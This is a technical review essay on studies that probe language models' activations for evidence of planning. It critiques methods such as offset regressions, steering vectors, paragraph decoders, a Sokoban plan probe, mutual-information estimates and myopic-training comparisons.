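Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, use a probe to predict a property of the whole response, such as its number of tokens, from the activations at the end of the prompt. They write the target as g(y), where y is the response and g is a rule that turns it into a single value. There is no offset, so each property needs one fit instead of a separate fit for each k. They count any non-trivial accuracy as evidence of "response planning", so their claim is about whether the property can be decoded from the activations.

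A probe can score high on a whole response and low on a single token using the same information, because random variation partly cancels out in a total. Suppose a model always answers in 20 sentences. The average sentence length varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 words, and single sentences vary independently around their prompt's average with a standard deviation of 5. A probe that reads only the prompt's average has an R² of 9/34, or 0.26, for the length of any one sentence. The same probe has an R² of 3,600/4,100, or 0.88, for the total length, because the variance between prompts is 60², or 3,600, and the variation between sentences adds only 20 × 25, or 500.

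### Six properties at the end of the prompt

Dong and colleagues chose six properties and two datasets for each. The table lists the model's task, the value the probe had to predict and the accuracy of guessing.

| Property | Task for the model | Target | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Answer a general question | Number of tokens | – |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps | – |
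| Character choice | Continue a story with one sentence that introduces an animal | One of four animals | 25% |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | One of five letters | 20% |
| Answer confidence | Analyse an exam question, then choose an option | Whether the choice is correct | 50% |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then support it or express doubt | Whether the verdict is correct | 50% |

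Despite its name, "answer confidence" measures whether the model is right, not how sure it is.

The experiments used Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, with greedy decoding. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. Their accuracy levelled off at about 8 to 32 hidden units, depending on the property, so they needed little computation of their own.

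Dong and colleagues present the scores as charts. They describe the correlations between predicted and true values for length and number of steps as strong in the tuned models and weaker but positive in the base models. For the other four properties, the probes beat chance on both kinds of model, which shows only that they do better than a predictor that hasn't read the prompt.

To get more data, the researchers also cut responses off at random points, several tokens before the key information appeared, and recorded the activations there, according to the appendix. This may have raised the scores, because the model may already have written "As she walked past the pond, she noticed a", which makes the next animal easier to guess than it was from the prompt. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the examples taken at the end of the prompt.

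Larger models gave better scores within each of four model families, which ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The comparison covered only response length and character choice, and the pattern didn't hold between families. Dong and colleagues take the trend within families as a sign that planning improves with size. A larger model may also represent the prompt more clearly or write more predictable responses, and either would also improve a probe's scores.

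They also tracked two properties during generation, the animal in a story and the correctness of an exam answer. Prediction accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as the model sketching the response, working on local wording and then returning to the plan. A simpler explanation also fits the curve. The activations summarise the question at the end of the prompt, then mostly help predict the next few words during the middle of the response. Near the end, the text has almost revealed the outcome.

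### How long will the model reason?

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* counted steps in ordinary responses. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* studied models that write long reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before they answer. The researchers recorded activations at the opening marker and fitted probes with LASSO regression to predict the number of reasoning tokens that followed. They used MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested each probe on a held-out tenth of the problems.

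The correlations above 0.8 held for models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the later layers gave the best predictions. The researchers tested on new problems, so overfitting can't explain the correlations, but the difficulty of the problems might.

MATH has five levels of difficulty, and the models reasoned for longer at higher levels. Suppose the levels are equally common, their average lengths are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, and lengths within each level have a standard deviation of 1,000. A probe that detected only the level would reach a correlation of 0.82 between predicted and actual length. The paper doesn't report the correlation within each level or a baseline that predicts length from the level or the wording of the problem.

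The researchers did go further than prediction. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the opening marker over the problems of one level and subtracted the average for the easiest level. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99 at the best layer (1 means identical directions), and they grew longer as the problems got harder. The researchers then averaged the four into a vector r and added it to the activations as the model wrote:

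h′ = h + λr

With λ below zero, the models reasoned for less time and usually made more mistakes, but their final answers stayed about the same length. With λ above zero, they mostly reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one 7-billion-parameter model used an average of 1,022 reasoning tokens at λ = −0.2, 6,998 without steering and 8,380 at λ = 0.2. The 14-billion-parameter version's reasoning got shorter whether λ was negative or positive, dropping from 6,366 tokens without steering to 5,137 at λ = 0.2.

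This is good evidence that the direction associated with difficulty affects how long a model reasons. It is weaker evidence that the model sets a length in advance, because the researchers added the vector at every layer and every position. With a positive λ, they found that it lowered the closing marker's score. A vector that makes stopping less likely at every step will lengthen the reasoning even if the model never set a length. They reply that changing the closing marker's score directly gave erratic results, and that the vector also made words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" more likely. That suggests the vector represents something broader than a signal to stop, such as the problem's difficulty. Adding it only at the opening marker would better test whether the model fixes a length before it starts reasoning.

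The researchers also applied the probe to the steering vector. It usually predicted a positive number of tokens, and they take this as further proof of the vector's role. A positive result shows only that the probe predicts longer reasoning, on average, for harder problems than for the easiest ones. This is because the vector is a difference between average activations and the probe is linear. Without the probe's constant term, its output for the vector equals its average prediction for harder problems minus its average prediction for the easiest ones.

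### What is the next paragraph about?

The studies so far reduced a response to a number or a category. *ParaScopes* tries to recover a response's content, one paragraph at a time. Under its definition, "planning at scale X exists if information about scale-X content is decodable" before the model generates that content. The paper acknowledges that a powerful probe could infer a plan that isn't there, and that a failed probe wouldn't rule out a plan.

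They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and read its activations at the break between two paragraphs. They then turned those activations into text in two ways.

- **Continuation.** They gave a copy of the model an empty context that contained only a paragraph break, put the saved activations in place of its own at every layer, and let it write. This needs no training.
- **Linear map.** They fitted a linear map from the activations to the 1,024 numbers that SONAR, a separate system for compressing text into a vector and expanding it again, assigns to the coming paragraph. SONAR's decoder then turned the predicted vector into text.

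For comparison, they gave the model only the first few tokens of the real paragraph, with no earlier text. As a ceiling, they also had it rewrite the paragraph with the full earlier text. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the decoded and real paragraphs, followed by two ratings from a language model judge.

| Source of the text | Similarity | Related topic or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
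|---|---|---|---|
| Empty context | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Continuation | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Full earlier text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The main result, that activations hold information equivalent to five or more tokens of future context, comes from the similarity column. It means that the decoded paragraph resembles the real one about as closely as a paragraph written by a model given only the real one's first five tokens. It doesn't mean that the next five tokens can be read from the activations. Five tokens can nearly settle a paragraph's topic, as in one example from the paper that begins "Understanding your migraine triggers".

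The decoders mostly recovered topics. For the migraine paragraph, the linear map produced advice about managing migraine symptoms, and the continuation method produced advice about sleep. For a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, the linear map produced text about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne.

The earlier text also reveals the topic. Each prompt gave a title and a list of topics to cover, so anyone who had read the prompt for the migraine article could have guessed the subject of its next paragraph. The five-token comparison omits this information. The full rewrite is the only comparison that includes it, and it scored far higher than either decoder. One could test whether the activations add anything beyond that text by fitting the same linear map from SONAR vectors of the prompt and the previous paragraph.

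Two further tests suggest that activations predict only a short way ahead. In the first, the researchers used a linear map to predict an outline of the whole text from the activations just after the prompt. The decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared at least minimal details with the real outline. The second test applied the continuation method around the paragraph break in texts by Gemma-2-9B. Across 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. In a related experiment, the prompt named both topics in advance. If it did here too, the model had the second topic available all along, but the topic could be read from the activations only when the model was about to write about it.

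### Answers the model has yet to work out

In these studies, a reader of the prompt could often make a fair guess at the target. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, included tasks where a quick reading of the prompt doesn't help, and followed the probes through the whole chain of reasoning. Their probe, Tele-Lens, transforms the activation vector H at one position into a new vector and sends it through the model's own output step:

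H̃ = GeLU((H + Emb(δ)) A) B

P = softmax(H̃ L)

Here δ is the offset, and Emb(δ) is a learned vector for that offset, so one probe works for every offset. The matrix A reduces the sum to 256 numbers, GeLU transforms each one nonlinearly, and B expands the result to full size. L is the model's output matrix, which stays fixed, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a model with 5,120 numbers per position, A and B together have about 2.6 million weights, a tenth of what a full matrix would have. To predict the final answer, Xu and colleagues drop Emb(δ). To predict the length of the reasoning, they replace the output step with a regression.

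They used 12 tasks in three groups:

- **Step-by-step procedures.** Parity asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Cycle asks whether a path leads from one point to another in a list of arrows. Subsum asks for the last digit of the largest sum obtainable from a list without using neighbouring numbers.
- **Maths and logic.** GSM8K, MATH, AIME, MuSR and Zebra.
- **Knowledge and reading.** CommonsenseQA, MMLU, QuALITY and GPQA.

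Every task had a fixed set of possible answers. The researchers added wrong options to the maths problems to make them multiple-choice. They ran Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. They regard the trained model as an upper bound on planning because it reasons briefly and decisively. Its reasoning averaged about 1,300 characters, compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B.

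On Parity, the models go through the sequence and keep a running count. The table shows the probability the probe assigned to the final answer, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Position in the reasoning | Trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Highest value afterwards | 0.99 | 0.97 |

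The prompt contains every digit, so the answer is fixed from the start, but the probe still did no better than chance with one digit left to count. A probe that read only the running count would not do much better, because the counted digit is common in these sequences. It makes up 44% and 64% of the paper's two examples, so the last digit is about as likely to flip the answer as to leave it unchanged. Predicting the answer one step early would require activations that combine the count with the remaining digit, and the probe results showed no sign of that. Results on Cycle were similar, with no signal until the model had traced a full path or returned to its starting point.

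These results don't show what a model might plan when it can work out the answer before it starts writing. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 46.8% on Parity and 45.4% on Cycle, no better than chance. It can't work out these answers in a single pass, so it had no answer to store at the start. It could still have planned a method, such as checking the digits one at a time, but an answer probe wouldn't detect that.

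On knowledge questions, the answer probe did better than chance within the first few tokens of the reasoning, especially on CommonsenseQA and MMLU. Dong and colleagues' multiple-choice result, which also used CommonsenseQA, shows an early signal too. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* adds a comparison with the model's direct answers, given without reasoning. Qwen3-32B got 77.6% of CommonsenseQA questions right when answering directly and 82.3% with reasoning. On almost every task, the best early probe was less accurate than the direct answer.

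Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan. The comparison supports this but doesn't settle it, because the answer may be present at the start of the reasoning in a form that Tele-Lens decodes poorly. At that point the model only has to produce an opening such as "Okay", whereas when it answers directly it has to produce the answer at the next position. Either way, if a model can nearly answer a question without reasoning, its activations can contain some information about the answer even if it hasn't planned the explanation.

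The trace is useful whatever its origin. The researchers stopped Qwen3-32B after five tokens of reasoning whenever the probe was confident, and had it answer directly. With their stricter threshold, they cut the reasoning short on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions and none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy over all tasks fell by 0.03 points.

### Regular text looks like foresight

Tele-Lens also predicted individual tokens up to eight places ahead. For the trained model, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Accuracy kept falling after that, most on tasks such as MMLU and GPQA. The probes could predict further ahead on Parity and Cycle, however.

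The trained model solves those two tasks in a fixed format, with one numbered line for each step. Many of the tokens eight places ahead are line numbers, arrows or repeated words, which are easy to predict from the format. Qwen3-32B writes about the same problems more loosely, with digressions and second checks, and the probe's accuracy on the regular tasks dropped significantly on its text. This weakens the idea that the trained model is an upper bound on planning, because training made its text more regular, and a probe would predict tokens further ahead in regular text even if the model planned no further.

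### The input-length shortcut

If a model has an overview of its reasoning from the start, its early activations should predict how long the reasoning will be. For most tasks, Xu and colleagues found weak or unstable correlations between predicted and actual length. The exceptions were Parity and Subsum, where the correlations were high in the trained model.

On Parity, the trained model writes roughly one line per digit, so a sequence of 80 digits leads to about twice as much reasoning as one of 40. A probe can therefore predict the length of the reasoning from the length of the input alone. On Cycle, the amount of reasoning depends on the distance between the two points, which the model finds by following the arrows, and length predictions were poor. Since all three tasks require long procedures, a general ability to foresee the length of a procedure should have helped on Cycle as well.

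The contrast is less clean than the paper suggests, because the shortcut also exists on Cycle, though it is weaker there. In half of the problems, all n arrows form one loop, and the distance between two random points averages n/2. In the other half, the arrows form two separate loops of n/2 arrows each, so the model returns to its starting point after n/2 steps. With n spread evenly over the even numbers from 4 to 100, the number of arrows alone accounts for about 58% of the variance in the number of steps, so a predictor that counted arrows would do fairly well. If the probe did worse than that, it missed information available in the prompt, and its failure is weaker evidence about whether the model encodes its reasoning length in advance. Reporting a regression of reasoning length on input length next to the probe's score for each task would show whether this happened.

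The same objection applies to most of what Dong and colleagues found. Longer maths problems tend to need more steps, and setting a story by a pond makes a duck a more likely choice of animal. They did try to prevent probes from relying on the next token alone. For example, if a prompt in French asks for "oui" or "non", the next token is enough to predict the language of the answer. They required the models to explain before answering, and discarded responses that gave the answer at the start or named the animal in the first two words. With these controls, the next token no longer reveals the target, but a probe could still infer it from the prompt.

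They also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, for instance training on GSM8K and testing on MATH. The predictions became less accurate but the correlations stayed strong, so the probes probably hadn't just learned the vocabulary of one dataset. They could still have relied on problem length and difficulty, which also carry over between datasets. In a third comparison, the models had to state in advance how long their response would be or which animal they would choose, and they did far worse than the probes. The models therefore can't report this information well, but the comparison doesn't show where the probes got it. None of the three checks used a predictor that reads the prompt's text, like the one Merzouk and colleagues fitted for response length.

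Input length is a less likely explanation for the result in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, because a short competition problem can be very hard. Difficulty is a more plausible shortcut. A model has to infer difficulty from the content of the problem, so reading it from the activations shows that the model has represented how hard the problem is. Steering along the difficulty direction shows that this representation affects the response's length, but not that the model has estimated a number of tokens or chosen a route through the problem.

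The two studies also differ on MATH. The earlier one reports correlations above 0.8, while Xu and colleagues don't list MATH among the tasks with predictable length. The studies used different models, and Xu and colleagues turned the problems into multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues also trained each length probe on all the tasks together, with activations from throughout the reasoning, whereas the earlier study trained its probes on MATH alone and only at the opening marker. Those specialised probes would probably do better at that position. Until someone runs both kinds of probe on the same responses, the weak correlations could be due to the probe as easily as to the model.

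A variant of Parity could separate the input-length shortcut from foresight. Every prompt would contain a 60-digit sequence with an instruction to stop counting at the first 9, so the reasoning would vary from one line to 60 while the input length stayed constant. Finding the first 9 is much easier than counting, so the model could plausibly do it before it starts counting. If a probe predicted the length of the reasoning on new sequences, the model must have located the stopping point in advance, though perhaps only to understand the request.

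## Can a plan exist where the regression finds none?

A model can hold a plan in a form that an offset regression doesn't detect. The regression finds information only if a weighted sum of the model's activations at one position predicts the average output at an exact distance from it. One study of a puzzle-playing network found a plan that probes at fixed distances had almost entirely missed.

### Plans for a place in the text

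A model can plan the last word of a line without planning how many tokens will come before it. Suppose a model settles on the rhyme at the line break, and the rhyme then comes 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 tokens later, equally often. At an offset of 8, the target is the rhyme in only one line in five. Suppose also that the word "a" appears at that offset in a quarter of lines. Unless the activations also reveal the length of the line, even a probe that reads the plan perfectly will do best by guessing "a" every time, so the plan adds nothing to its accuracy.

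Researchers can avoid this if they define the target by its role, as Ma and Rui did when they trained probes to predict the rhyme wherever it occurred. In most text, though, researchers don't know in advance which roles a model plans for.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, criticise earlier studies for assuming a fixed distance between a plan and the planned token. They searched for plans in code by Gemma-2-2B and found them at different distances. In one program, a model feature pointed to the word "sort" just before the model wrote "digits" and called the sort function. In another, a feature pointed to a "1" that came 11 tokens later. Suppressing either feature changed the code and removed the later token.

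They also report a feature at the word "find" that pointed to a "2" more than 160 tokens later, in a formula for tetrahedral numbers. This case is doubtful because, if the task reads "find the nth tetrahedral number", the model processed "find" before the words that specify the formula.

### Information spread over several positions

Later positions can attend to many earlier ones, so a model can spread a plan across several vectors. Suppose a later number is the sum of two unrelated quantities with equal variance, and the model stores one at the line break and the other at the word before it. A probe at either position alone has an R² of 0.5, while a probe that reads both has an R² of 1.

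Reading more positions makes overfitting easier, since ten positions in Llama-3.1-8B supply 40,960 columns. It also doesn't always help. Suppose each of two positions stores a yes or a no at random, and the model writes 180 if they match and 170 if they differ. A linear probe gets an R² of 0 from either position alone and from both together, because no weighted sum of the two can detect a match.

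### Information in a nonlinear form

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. A recurrent network carries a single vector from step to step, so after the last symbol, that vector is its only record of what it has to write. The activations must therefore contain the later outputs.

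They then looked in the vector for a separate set of directions for each symbol, and tested these sets by swapping them between sequences. The swaps always produced the intended sequence when the vector had 1,024 numbers and never did when it had 48 or 64, although these small networks repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly. The small networks stored all the symbols in the same directions but at different scales. Edits that took the scale into account worked 83% and 87% of the time.

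Suppose a network outputs digits and stores its next three, 4, 7 and 2, as the single number 472. Anyone who knows the scheme can recover all three exactly. But if the digits are random, a linear regression on the stored number has an R² of 0.99 for the first digit, 0.01 for the second and 0.0001 for the third. Plotting R² against offset would make the network appear to plan only one step ahead.

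Csordás and colleagues tested edits rather than probes, so their results don't show how badly a regression would do on these networks. The larger networks used separate directions, and language models have thousands of numbers at each position. But language models also have far more to store, so the risk is hard to estimate.

### Several candidates with the same average

A regression that minimises squared error predicts an average, so it can't distinguish contexts that differ only in the spread of possible outputs. Suppose half the contexts in a dataset lead a model to write 150 or 200 with equal probability, and the other half lead it to write 170 or 180 with equal probability. The average is 175 in both cases, so the best prediction is 175 everywhere and R² is 0.

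The activations may still distinguish the two cases perfectly. One coordinate could be 1 in the contexts that lead to 150 or 200 and 0 in the others. A probe with a different target would find it:

- The squared distance from 175 is always 625 in one case and 25 in the other, so a probe for that distance has an R² of 1.
- A classifier that chooses among the four numbers is right half the time with the coordinate and a quarter of the time without it.
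- The 10th percentile of the model's distribution is 150 in one case and 170 in the other, so a probe for quantiles would also separate them.

A model may hold several candidates in ordinary text too. In the carrot couplet, both "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break.

### A plan on a Sokoban board

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a plan that probes at fixed offsets miss. The paper studies a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates them three times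 before each move.

One set of probes was close to an offset regression. For each distance from 1 to 10 moves ahead, a linear probe used all 2,048 activations in a layer to predict the player's move. A baseline probe used the board instead. The activation probes did slightly better than this baseline.

Another set of probes predicted what would happen at each square, without predicting when. Bush and colleagues defined two targets:

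- **Agent Approach Direction** records whether the player will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction the next time.
- **Box Push Direction** records whether the player will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction the next time.

Each target has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Since "never" is correct for most squares, the researchers used macro F1, a score that weights all five values equally and is 1 for perfect predictions. They tested the probes on new levels. The table shows their published scores averaged over the five values.

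| What the probe read | Approach direction | Push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Contents of the square and its neighbours | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations at the square (range over layers) | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |

The single-square baseline is weak because the contents of one square give little information about the rest of the board. Its score doubled when the probe's input included the neighbouring squares. The gap therefore shows that the network had computed something about the whole board, but not necessarily that it had a plan.

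Two other results make a plan much more likely. In one test, the researchers kept the player still for the first five moves of each game. The board stayed the same, yet the probes' predictions of later moves improved over the network's 15 updates during that time. The improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

The other test changed the network's activations. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally chose the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route and one of its direction vectors to the first square of the long route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

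For player routes, this worked in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. For box routes, it worked in 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32%. The "never" vectors might have acted like walls instead of altering a plan. Either way, the network had to work out most of the long route itself, because the researchers marked only its first square.

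The probes for moves at fixed distances had access to every number that the square probes used. But to read a sequence of moves from the squares, one has to find the player, read the direction stored there, go to the next square and repeat. A linear probe can't do this, because the weight it gives each number doesn't change with the player's position. Bush and colleagues add that it is usually unclear which of several planned paths the player will follow first.

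Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a similar network and found that it stored the timing of moves only loosely. Some of the numbers at each square predicted moves up to about ten steps away, and others predicted moves further off. If two boxes were due to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term numbers stored the later push until the earlier one was over, and then the short-term numbers stored it. Separate numbers identified the player's next move almost perfectly, but the researchers found none that stood for, say, the move seven steps ahead.

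Researchers also identified 59 sets of numbers in the network that were linked to paths. Erasing what these sets had carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 of them, chosen at random, lowered it by 41.3%, while doing it to the 37 sets not linked to paths lowered it by 10.5%. The network therefore relied on the stored paths to solve levels.

In Sokoban, researchers can use the board to decide what to look for. Prose has no comparable grid, so a low score at every offset may mean that the researcher tested the wrong targets.

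### Counting codes instead of fitting probes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, also found little with probes at fixed offsets. They trained small language models on sentences from an artificial grammar. For each offset, they trained a two-layer neural network to predict the token at that offset from the activations at every layer and position of the text so far. The probes clearly beat chance only on the next token. Similar probes that predicted later final-layer vectors had about the same error at every offset, and the researchers called the results inconclusive. These probes could combine positions and detect nonlinear patterns, so an inability to do either doesn't explain the results. However, each probe had to learn from several hundred thousand input numbers.

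The researchers instead measured mutual information between compressed summaries of the activations, in three steps.

1. **Compress.** A neural network assigns the activations on the text so far to one of 256 codes, and learns to reconstruct them from the code. Another network does the same with 64 codes for the final-layer vector at a later position.
2. **Count.** The researchers run many texts through the model and count how often each pair of codes occurs together.
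3. **Compare.** They calculate how far these counts depart from what independent codes would give:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

In the example with an average of 175, let a be the type of context and b the number that the model writes. Each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 1/4, while p(a) is 1/2 and p(b) is 1/4. The ratio p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b)) is 2 for every pair, so the mutual information is 1 bit, although R² is 0.

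Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided each value by the largest one in the same experiment, so their curves show how the information changes with distance but not how much there is. For the grammar, the value ten tokens after the first prediction was about a fifth of the peak.

The curve was different for path-finding puzzles, where information about later points stayed high. Each prompt listed connections between numbered points in random order, and the model wrote a path from point 1 to point 2. In short puzzles, with two points to fill in, the codes held more information about the second of these than the first. The researchers compare this to working backwards from the goal.

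Each puzzle had two correct paths and at least one decoy that started at point 1 but never reached point 2. When the model solved a puzzle, the researchers tested whether its activations also held information about the other correct path. In models with ordinary next-token training, the codes held 7.6 times as much information about that path as about a decoy in short puzzles, and 1.45 times as much in long ones. These ratios aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used one code for a whole short path but averaged over separate points for long paths.

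### Does mutual information resist confounds?

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call their measure "confound-resistant" because it involves no probe trained to predict a target. The measure does avoid the choice of a linear form and a single average. They also object that a probe makes no errors on a constant target, even if the activations contain no information about it. Raw error has this problem, but R² does not, because it compares the probe with a constant guess. Their other objection is that usable information grows when a researcher multiplies the target by a constant, but R² stays at 0.5 in their own example.

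Mutual information still includes any dependence that comes from shared context. The earlier random lists of heights, with a lasting level and a fading deviation, involve no plan. If their noise is normally distributed, the mutual information between the activations and a later height is −½ log₂(1 − R²). This gives 1.40 bits for the next height, 0.88 for the third, and at least 0.66 at every distance. After division by the largest value, the curve levels off at 0.47. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret a value well above zero at long distances as a sign of forward-looking processing, so these lists would show that sign too.

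The path-finding results have a similar weakness. In the short puzzles, point 2 has exactly two neighbours, both on correct paths, while point 1 has at least four. The other points have random labels from a set of 26. Looking up the neighbours of point 2 narrows the second missing point from 26 options to 2, which gives 3.7 bits of information. Looking up the neighbours of point 1 gives at most 2.7 bits about the first missing point. A model that looked up these neighbours without finding a path could produce the same pattern. The researchers do mention that the prompt leaves less uncertainty about the second point.

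The same lookup could explain the result for alternative paths. Unlike a decoy, the unwritten correct path includes a neighbour of point 2. The researchers point out that the correct and decoy paths share no intermediate points, which rules out simple overlap as the explanation. But the prompt contains both paths and shows which one connects to the goal.

The measure can also miss a plan. For the grammar, it compresses an average of about 135,000 numbers into one of 256 codes, which carries at most 8 bits. The reconstruction error was 47% of the size of the original activations for the grammar and 75% for the short puzzles. The compressor keeps what most helps reconstruction, so it could discard a plan that takes up a small part of the activations.

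Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that the codes lose information, and they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Their method correctly ranked cases in artificial data with known mutual information. This supports the estimates but doesn't show where the dependence comes from. A useful control would be to compress the text of each prompt into 256 codes, without using the model's activations, and repeat the calculation.

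## Does training make a model prepare information for later tokens?

Neither R² nor mutual information can show why a model's activations contain information about later text. Wu and colleagues set out two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at position t because it will help at later positions, even though it doesn't help with token t+1. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with token t+1, and the same information happens to be useful later.

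The carrot couplet could involve either pre-caching or breadcrumbs. At the line break, the model's immediate task is to predict "His". If it works out "rabbit" there, and this doesn't help it predict "His", it is pre-caching. If it represents only the poem's topic and form, which do help it predict "His", those features are breadcrumbs, and a probe could also use them.

### How later losses train earlier positions

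During training, software calculates the model's loss at each position, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the total loss, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To trace where the gradient comes from, Wu and colleagues treat each position i as if it had its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. With ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, the gradient is

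gradient = Σᵢ Σ_(j≥i) ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

For a text with three predictions, this sum has six terms. Three connect the weights at a position with the loss at the same position. The other three connect the weights at position 1 with the losses at positions 2 and 3, and the weights at position 2 with the loss at position 3. They exist because attention gives later positions access to earlier vectors. A change to the computation at position 1 can therefore lower the loss at position 3, which is how these three terms can train a model to pre-cache.

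In myopic training, later positions still read the vectors at earlier positions, but the gradient calculation treats those vectors as fixed. The model can learn to use whatever information is at earlier positions, but later losses no longer train it to put any there.

The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. Researchers estimate it by training one model of each kind on the same data. A small gap means that a model can do nearly as well without pre-caching. The ordinary model may still be pre-caching, because pre-caching could raise the loss on the current token almost as much as it lowers the loss on later tokens. For example, if it raised the first by 0.30 and lowered the second by 0.32, the gap would be only 0.02.

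To check for this, Wu and colleagues also train a model that reads its earlier vectors from a frozen copy of the ordinary model. Since the frozen copy does all the preparation, the new model can use all its computation to predict the next token. Any improvement over the ordinary model estimates how much next-token performance the ordinary model loses by preparing for later tokens.

### A task that requires preparation

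Wu and colleagues first tested a task that a small network can hardly solve without pre-caching. At each position n, the network reads a random number xₙ and a marker that shows which of two answers to give:

- with probability p, yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)
- otherwise, yₙ = xₙ

The value of sin(10xₙ) never helps with the answer at position n, but it may be needed for any of the next ten answers. A two-layer transformer can compute this sine at each position in the first layer, then read ten stored values in the second layer and add them. Without the stored values, the second layer has to compute ten sines at once, which is much harder for a network of this size.

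The table shows the loss divided by p. For comparison, Wu and colleagues give a loss of 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

| p | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did little better than the constant answer. The ordinary models learned to store the sines even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the stored values go unused (0.99¹⁰ is 0.904).

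Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary models after the first layer. This is more informative than most probe results, because sin(10x) completes a cycle each time x rises by 0.63, and its correlation with x is below 10⁻²⁰. A linear predictor can therefore learn almost nothing about the sine from the input, so a successful probe must be using something the network computed. The researchers scored the probes on the data used to fit them, but with 128 numbers per vector and 50,000 sequences, overfitting could have raised the scores very little.

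An offset regression on this network's outputs would be much less informative. When p = 1, every answer is a sum of ten independent terms. After the first layer, the vector at position n holds sin(10xₙ), which is one of the terms in each of the next ten answers, so a probe would have an R² of 0.1 at each of those offsets. After the second layer, the vector also holds the sum for the current answer. This sum shares nine of its ten terms with the next answer, which gives an R² of 0.81, and sin(10xₙ), which is still in the vector, raises it to 0.91. But later positions cannot read this vector, because the second layer is the last. The information that the network prepared for later positions has an R² of only 0.1, and most of the 0.91 comes from autocorrelation between answers.

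The stored sine isn't a plan either, because it describes a number the network has already read, and the later answer also depends on inputs that haven't arrived yet.

Multiplication experiments with a GPT-2-sized model gave a similar result. When multiplying a four-digit and an eight-digit number, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. In a second experiment, padding each number with more zeros improved the ordinary model's accuracy, but the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model uses the extra positions for intermediate calculations, which myopic training doesn't reward because they don't help predict another zero.

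### How much preparation does ordinary text reward?

For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Reads earlier vectors from the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No attention to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model typically gives the correct token a probability about 11% lower. Access to earlier positions makes a far larger difference, lowering the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so the myopic model gets about 94% of the benefit. Ordinary training also worsens the loss on the current token by only 0.02, so the small gap doesn't seem to mask a large trade-off. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens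 in models of this size.

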